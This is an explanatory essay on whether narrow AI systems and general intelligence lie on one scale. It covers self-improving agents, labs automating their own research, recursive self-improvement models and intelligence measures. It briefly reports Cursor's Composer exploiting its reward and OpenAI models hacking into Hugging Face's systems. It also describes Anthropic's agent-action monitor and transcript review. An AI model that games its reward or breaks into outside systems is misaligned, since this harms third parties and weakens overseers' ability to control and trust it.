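Scores rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The language model stayed the same throughout each test, so the gains came from changes to the code around it, such as better editing tools. The full system also beat a version in which the original agent made every change. This suggests that the agents got better at improving agents, as well as at solving the test problems.

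The bounded-adaptation argument fits these agents less well, because they can rewrite part of the update rule U. They cannot change the language model, the benchmark or the rule for picking parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that some newer systems, such as Hyperagents, can also edit their procedure for making changes. Python can express any computation, so the function set excludes almost nothing. In practice, the agents are limited by what the language model can propose and what the benchmark rewards.

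### The operators' tasks today

AI companies now use agents for much of their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of tasks to launch them and 25% of tasks to write code for running finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a 29% success rate for building the environments in which models are trained and tested.

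OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The table shows how software and people typically divide the work.

| Operators' task | What software now does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a failure | Watches training runs and screens agents' actions | What counts as a failure, and how to respond to serious ones |
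| Choose data | Writes and weights training examples, as for Gboard's proofreader | Which abilities to train, and which sources to use |
| Set the objective | Proposes intermediate goals, such as the next feature to add | The final goal and how to score it |
| Change the design | Writes code and tries variations | Most of the main ideas |
| Test | Runs benchmarks and discards versions that fail | Which tests to trust |
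| Release | Can put out a routine update that passes its tests | Whether to release a major model, and when to withdraw it |

Software also affects which failures people see. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any given time in August. An automatic monitor checks every action before it runs, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. The company's monitoring also flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and software largely selects the 50 or so that people judge.

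The division of design work between people and software may be changing. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas they named for the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, the company's September model. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a modification. Researchers working on later training stages and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named for both models, Infobae reports.

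### Where the system ends

If an agent redesigns a search ranker and releases the new version without asking anyone, the agent has done the operators' work and the ranker has not changed itself. But if the agent counts as part of a larger system, the same change is adaptation in use. Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services draws the boundary this widely by including the AI that helps develop new services.

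Moving a system's boundary can change how we describe it without changing the system. If Google's engineers counted as part of its search engine, the search engine would have been improving itself since 1998, but the software would be the same. We learn something new from the wider boundary only to the extent that software makes decisions people used to make. The most important decisions are what objective to set and what to release, because people who make both can reject anything the software does in between.

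People still set the objective in the clearest cases. Users write AlphaEvolve's evaluator, researchers chose the Darwin Gödel Machine's benchmarks, and Cursor's staff had to repair the reward when Composer exploited it. But if a company told its agents only to "make the next model better" and let them choose the tests, people would formally have set the objective but would have decided little about the result.

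People can also still stop the work. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked into Hugging Face's systems. But the pause came after the break-in, so the power to stop training or withhold a model does not prevent harm during development. People have kept most of the control over objectives and releases, even though software now does a significant share of the coding and testing.

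### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude models "lead" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5. At AL3, Claude "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL5 as finding a problem, working out what to do, testing a solution and deploying it without human involvement. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

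Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. An independent check is important because a model might misjudge its own contribution. The levels also show how Claude and people divide a task but show little about how much the task matters, so Claude could lead a quarter of the work without making research a quarter faster.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the speed of progress more directly, with access to Anthropic's internal data from August to October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use. If that share applies to the extra speed, AI use alone would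 have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

This is stronger evidence than staff surveys. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave these answers very little weight. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised the sample size and framing of the company's survey evidence, and noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

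The November estimate relies on tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

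In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could handle a whole research project. They took the questions behind two unpublished papers and gave an agent six days, $3,000 of access to Claude Opus 4.8 and additional computing power for experiments. The agent did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the original papers reviewed its two papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

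In both projects, the agent proposed directions similar to those of the original authors, then tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. It dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours and used less than half its model budget. Automated reviews identified many of the problems that the authors later raised, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

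Two projects are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Stronger models have since appeared. Still, the results fit OpenAI's uneven figures and suggest that agents had more trouble judging whether research was worthwhile than carrying it out.

### When improvement would sustain itself

If AI speeds up AI research, each improvement can help produce the next, but the gains can still shrink. Suppose one advance adds 10 points to a model's ability, and each gain leads to a gain half as large in the next generation. The later gains are 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and the total never exceeds 20 points. If each gain is instead 1.2 times the last, the later gains are 12, 14.4 and 17.3, and they keep growing.

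*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this kind of multiplier a reproduction number. It depends on how much AI helps research and how quickly further progress becomes harder. Improvements compound only if the number is above 1. Progress can still be rapid below 1 if other things drive it, such as more researchers and chips.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a similar condition. In their model, progress accelerates without any increase in staff or computing power if

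r × e × c > 1.

- r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to reach the same ability.
- e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.
- c is the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7.

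Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because they estimate that efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. c is about 6.5, based on benchmark data. Therefore e must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra index point would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

The evidence for e is weak, so the researchers made a rough estimate. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. That makes r × e × c about 0.6, well below the threshold.

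The engineers probably overestimated their gain, so the true figure is probably even lower. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the latest points are worth more than the earlier ones. METR's later finding that progress had doubled is consistent with stronger feedback, but it does not show that the loop has crossed the threshold, because the condition concerns what would happen if staff and computing power stopped growing. METR measured progress at a company that could add both.

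Bottlenecks could also weaken the feedback. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 1 unit of resources, and AI can improve only the second. If AI cuts the second process to 0.01 units, the total falls from 2 units to 1.01, and further improvement can save at most another 0.01. Anthropic has met a similar limit because Claude now writes code faster than people can review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

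Even a self-sustaining loop might not make AI more general. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broader abilities that matter to the economy. Progress in the first could accelerate without the second, because a program can easily check whether new code runs faster but not whether a research question is worth asking. The loop might still produce something widely useful, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

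The software that now does operators' work relies on language models that were already general, so it is weak evidence that spellers and rankers could reach general intelligence through tuning alone. Under the bounded-adaptation argument, a conventional speller or ranker cannot propose a new design for itself. An agent could redesign either one, and might use people's corrections or clicks to test whether the new version was better.

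## Whether narrow and general systems lie on one scale

A speller that cannot redesign itself could still belong at the low end of a scale with general intelligence at the top. To test this, we need a single measure that can score a speller, a recogniser, a ranker and a general model. Researchers have proposed several but disagree about how much weight to give skill at one task.

### Universal intelligence

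Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed perhaps the broadest measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They treat every task as a repeated exchange in which an agent acts and its environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. An intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

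An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every computable environment, with more weight on simpler environments:

Υ(π) = the sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is the total reward, never more than 1, that it can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about a millionth. The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what we have seen.

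On this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low. It plays chess extremely well, but chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue does badly in the others. Legg and Hutter compare it with a simple learner that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. It takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. The learner would play terrible chess, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities in a huge number of environments.

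A speller is in much the same position as Deep Blue. An environment that rewards correct English spelling would have a long description, because it would need something like a word list. Even if the description took only 1,000 bits, far too few for a word list, the environment's weight would be about 10^(−301), so improving a speller from useless to perfect would add almost nothing to its score. The score would still be slightly above zero, because some environments give a reward whatever the agent does. The same reasoning applies to a recogniser and a conventional ranker.

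The table-keeping learner closely resembles the live bandit in a search engine. Some narrow products therefore contain a learning rule that is more general than the product. Engineers make the product narrow by choosing what the rule can observe, which actions it can take and what counts as a reward.

Legg and Hutter also describe a series of gradually better learners. One remembers the last two cycles instead of one, so it can learn to alternate between two actions. Another considers the next two rewards, so it will give up a small reward at the bottom of a playground slide to climb up and earn a larger one. These learners form a real continuum, and its defenders can point to how simple the first one is. But the first learner is already general, and each improvement comes from a design change that the earlier version could not have learned from experience.

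Nobody can calculate exactly where a current language model belongs on this scale, because K is not computable. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build. Legg and Hutter were unsure where even humans belong, since their brains are specialised for human senses. A language model can find patterns in many kinds of text, so it would presumably score far higher than a speller.

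The scores also depend on the programming language used to write the descriptions. In a language contrived to describe the spelling environment in a single bit, a perfect speller would score about 0.5. Legg and Hutter suggest allowing only simple languages, but concede that nobody has found an elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. These problems support Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view that any single measure of general intelligence is partly arbitrary.

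### Performance and generality

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems separately on performance (how well a system does compared with people who have the relevant skill) and generality (the range of tasks it can do), rather than combining the two into a single number. The table shows some of the paper's examples.

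| Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and other chatbots of 2023 |
| Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant | None yet |
| Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
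| Superhuman: better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

Grammarly, which checks spelling and grammar, is two levels higher than the chatbots in performance but is in the narrow column. If its developers kept improving it, it would move down that column toward AlphaFold without getting closer to the general column. To qualify as general, a system has to do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues consider learning essential because developers cannot prepare a system in advance for every use.

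Alexa contains a speech recogniser, but the rating applies to the whole assistant. Search engines appear only in a separate table about autonomy, as an example of a tool that people fully control, so search rankers have no rating.

Morris and colleagues describe their table as a way to classify systems, including narrow ones, "on the path to AGI". However, they do not explain how a system would move from the narrow column to the general one. They say that progress between levels may be uneven, and that a system that becomes able to learn new skills may advance much faster. This forecast makes sense for systems that can already learn a variety of things, but it does not explain how Grammarly could become general.

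The two columns also have no category between narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports this criticism from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who propose five levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). At the highest level, a system can do every cognitive task that humans can. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (Zhang, Qi and Zhou, 2024) adds a "Broad" column. This column includes "specialised generalists", which perform better than 90% of experts in at least one field and at least as well as an unskilled person in most others.

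With more levels, generality looks more like a continuum. But the closest examples Zhang, Qi and Zhou give are medical systems built on language models. Their developers made a general system better at medicine, so these examples do not show a narrow system becoming broad.

### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use a single score for general intelligence in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The score is out of 100, with 10 points for each of ten broad abilities. These abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition based on more than a century of research with psychological tests.

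| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Knowledge of English usage, including spelling, punctuation and capitalisation, is worth 3 points. A perfect proofreader with no other ability would therefore score at most 3 out of 100, and a program that corrected only spelling would score less. A perfect speech recogniser would score 4. There is no item for ranking documents, so a perfect ranker would score nothing.

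GPT-4 got 1 of the 3 points for English usage, and GPT-5 got all 3. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute GPT-4's trouble with proofreading to its poor grasp of the letters within words, its short context and its imprecise working memory. GPT-5 improved in these respects, and these broader improvements made it better at a narrow task.

Because the total is a sum, a speller and a recogniser sold as a package could score up to 7, even if neither could use the other's results. A developer could raise the score further by adding more narrow programs, but would eventually reach items that test whether the system can solve new problems. In one, the system must work out an unstated rule from feedback on its guesses. A program with one rule built in would fail as soon as the tester changed the rule.

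Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total score. A system with 90 points but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They recommend reporting all ten scores and say that their weights are only one reasonable choice. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) criticizes existing measures more broadly, for not covering the whole of human cognition and for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

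The long-term memory storage tests that produced the zeros include remembering a shopping list from earlier in the day and continuing to apply a user's corrections without a reminder. A personal dictionary that learns a user's unusual words does a very small part of this, although it would earn no points. Simple adaptive software thus had a trace of an ability that Hendrycks and colleagues found almost entirely missing from a far more general model. If narrow and general systems lay on one scale, we would expect the more general system to have every ability of the narrower one.

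### Learning unfamiliar tasks

The AI researcher François Chollet would give a speller little or no credit for its accuracy. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his 2019 argument that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can increase with enough training data without the system gaining any general ability to reason. Chollet proposed instead measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills.

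Suppose two programs reach 90% accuracy on an unfamiliar task, one after 10 examples and the other after 10 million. They are equally skilled at the task, but the first learns far more efficiently. Under the bounded-adaptation argument, a conventional spell-checker could not learn to rank web pages from any number of examples, so its skill at spelling would not count toward general intelligence.

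A speech recogniser that adapts to its user learns efficiently, because it can adjust to a new voice from about a minute of speech. This may be the best argument that adaptive software has a small amount of general intelligence. But recognising a new voice is only a variation on a task the recogniser already does.

ARC-AGI-3, from Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a system can work out what to do in unfamiliar game-like environments. People can solve all of them. According to the foundation, the best score by a leading model was 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. A speller, recogniser or ranker could not attempt the test, because it cannot take actions in a game.

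GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the day it scored 62.7%. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The foundation treats results from its standard harness as comparable between companies. The 99.9% came from a second harness, which let the model use OpenAI's features for managing context. That score may be a fair guide to what the model can do with good supporting software, but comparing it with the 0.50% from March would credit the model with an improvement that came partly from the harness. The foundation did not claim on the basis of either score that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

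### Adaptability and the effort of a new task

In *Essentials of general intelligence*, the AI developer Peter Voss (2002) equates generality with adaptability and describes it as a continuum. The continuum runs from hard-coded responses, through the flexibility of an animal such as a dog, to human learning.

Yet Voss contrasts general intelligence sharply with specialised abilities such as speech recognition. He cares much more about whether a system can acquire new knowledge and skills than about how many it already has. A dog cannot transcribe a sentence, but it can learn many things that nobody prepared it for, so it is much further along his continuum than a speech recogniser. He also thinks that flexibility comes at the expense of performance on specific tasks. Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if its designers had also made it able to learn language and direct air traffic.

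According to Voss, people who select and format data for a program supply some of the intelligence behind the result. He would therefore consider a speller less intelligent if it depends on engineers to choose its logs and supply a trusted dictionary.

Voss expected research on specialised systems to converge with research on general intelligence, but slowly and inefficiently. He planned to start with animal-level learning, using a network that reorganised itself as it learned, and to add language later. Developers of language models instead started with language, training networks with a fixed structure on huge collections of text. We can still use his continuum to compare systems, even though the broadest ones so far weren't built the way he recommended.

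The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a "ladder of generality", on which each rung reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do a new task. Suppose a company wants to sort customer complaints by urgency. With conventional software, a programmer would have to write the sorting rules. With a trainable classifier, the company could reuse the program but would need thousands of labelled complaints. GPT-3 might need only a few examples, and a current chat model might need only a sentence of instructions.

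A ladder like this puts narrow and general systems on one scale more naturally than a test score does. But a system's rung depends on how people can give it new tasks, so a poor spelling program and an excellent one with the same design are on the same rung. Reaching the next rung requires a new method, and we can't infer how many rungs remain from the ones already reached.

The table compares the three narrow systems with general models on the four main measures.

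| Measure | Speller | Recogniser | Ranker | General model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Unknown, but probably much higher |
| Levels of AGI | Expert, narrow (Grammarly) | Competent, narrow (Alexa as a whole) | No rating | Emerging, general (chatbots of 2023) |
| A Definition of AGI | At most 3 out of 100 | At most 4 | 0 | 57 (GPT-5) |
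| Learning unfamiliar tasks | None | New voices only | New preferences among pages only | 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 (GPT-6 Astra) |

The scale claim is therefore true in a weak sense, since people can put all these systems on a common measure if they accept somewhat arbitrary weights. But perfecting a speller would not bring it much closer to general intelligence on any of these measures. Morris and colleagues give a speller the most credit, but only for performance.

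### The first-step fallacy

In the 1960s, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel criticized AI researchers for treating limited early success as a sign of eventual success. He called this the first-step fallacy. Calling something a "first step" assumes that there is a last step and that the same path leads to it.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the term. Mitchell quotes him describing the fallacy as the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI", so that even a trivial improvement counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Mitchell gives Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3 as examples of systems that people had described as a first step or a step toward something greater.

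A monkey that climbs 30 metres up a tree gets closer to the moon, by about 0.000008% of the distance, but this doesn't show that it could get there by climbing. Trees stop growing at some height, and the monkey has no way to go on from the top.

But the analogy persuades us partly because we already know that trees do not reach the moon. In 1926, Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket, which rose about 12 metres. Many monkeys had climbed higher, so anyone who judged by height alone would have put the monkey ahead. Yet 43 years later, astronauts landed on the moon using rockets that worked on the same principle as Goddard's. An observer in 1926 could have seen the difference by asking what limited each method. A monkey needs something to climb, whereas a rocket carries its own fuel and oxygen and can keep accelerating in empty space.

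The first-step argument therefore shows that early success does not guarantee general intelligence, without ruling out a path to it. The bounded-adaptation argument does rule out that path for a conventional speller, because the speller's function set limits it much as the height of the tree limits the monkey. A new system with a richer function set and a broader objective needs a separate assessment.

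Mitchell seems to accept a limited conclusion of this kind. The workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises her as arguing that narrow and general intelligence may differ significantly, and that advances in narrow intelligence may not apply to general intelligence. Dreyfus went further and doubted that AI was possible at all. To support this doubt, he needed a specific obstacle as well as the fallacy, and he named common sense, which Mitchell also emphasises.

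Common sense looks like less of an obstacle than it did in 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 full marks for it, using questions such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Mitchell would probably reply that benchmarks often test only a limited version of the ability they are named after, and that models can find shortcuts to the right answers. GPT-5 also got no points for visual reasoning, which includes judging how objects would move or fit together. The results still count against the idea that language models would be unable to handle everyday knowledge.

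Another speaker at the workshop, the complexity scientist David Krakauer, was more willing to call a narrowly competent system intelligent. He sees intelligence as acquiring rules and representations that help solve problems. This would let researchers study how each species solves its own problems without ranking it against humans. On this view, a speller that learns useful rules from a log could have some intelligence, but it need not be a step toward anything more general.

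### GPT-3 as a test case

The AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed with part of Mitchell's argument. He thought people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with very little. But he considered it misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step toward general intelligence, because few-shot learning, or picking up a task from a few examples, was so important. GPT-3 had therefore made some progress across that gap.

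Ngo's reply looks stronger now than it did in 2021. OpenAI extended the method behind GPT-3, and two of its later models scored 27 and 57 out of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure. Deep Blue is a better example for Mitchell. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat, would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people had done significant work on it.

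GPT-3 may have been a step toward much broader systems but not toward full general intelligence. GPT-5 still scored zero for long-term memory storage, and its successors may need a different method to learn continually. Success on ARC-AGI-3 makes a general limit on learning unfamiliar tasks less plausible, but the test covers only some of the tasks people can learn.

GPT-3 is also an odd example of narrow intelligence because it was already fairly broad. Its later history shows a broad system leading to broader ones. Ngo's view of GPT-3 and Mitchell's view of spellers can therefore both be right.

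A shared scale would not have settled their disagreement. Hendrycks and colleagues' test could give low scores to both a speller and GPT-3, but researchers could not tell from the scores alone which design they could develop into something like GPT-5.
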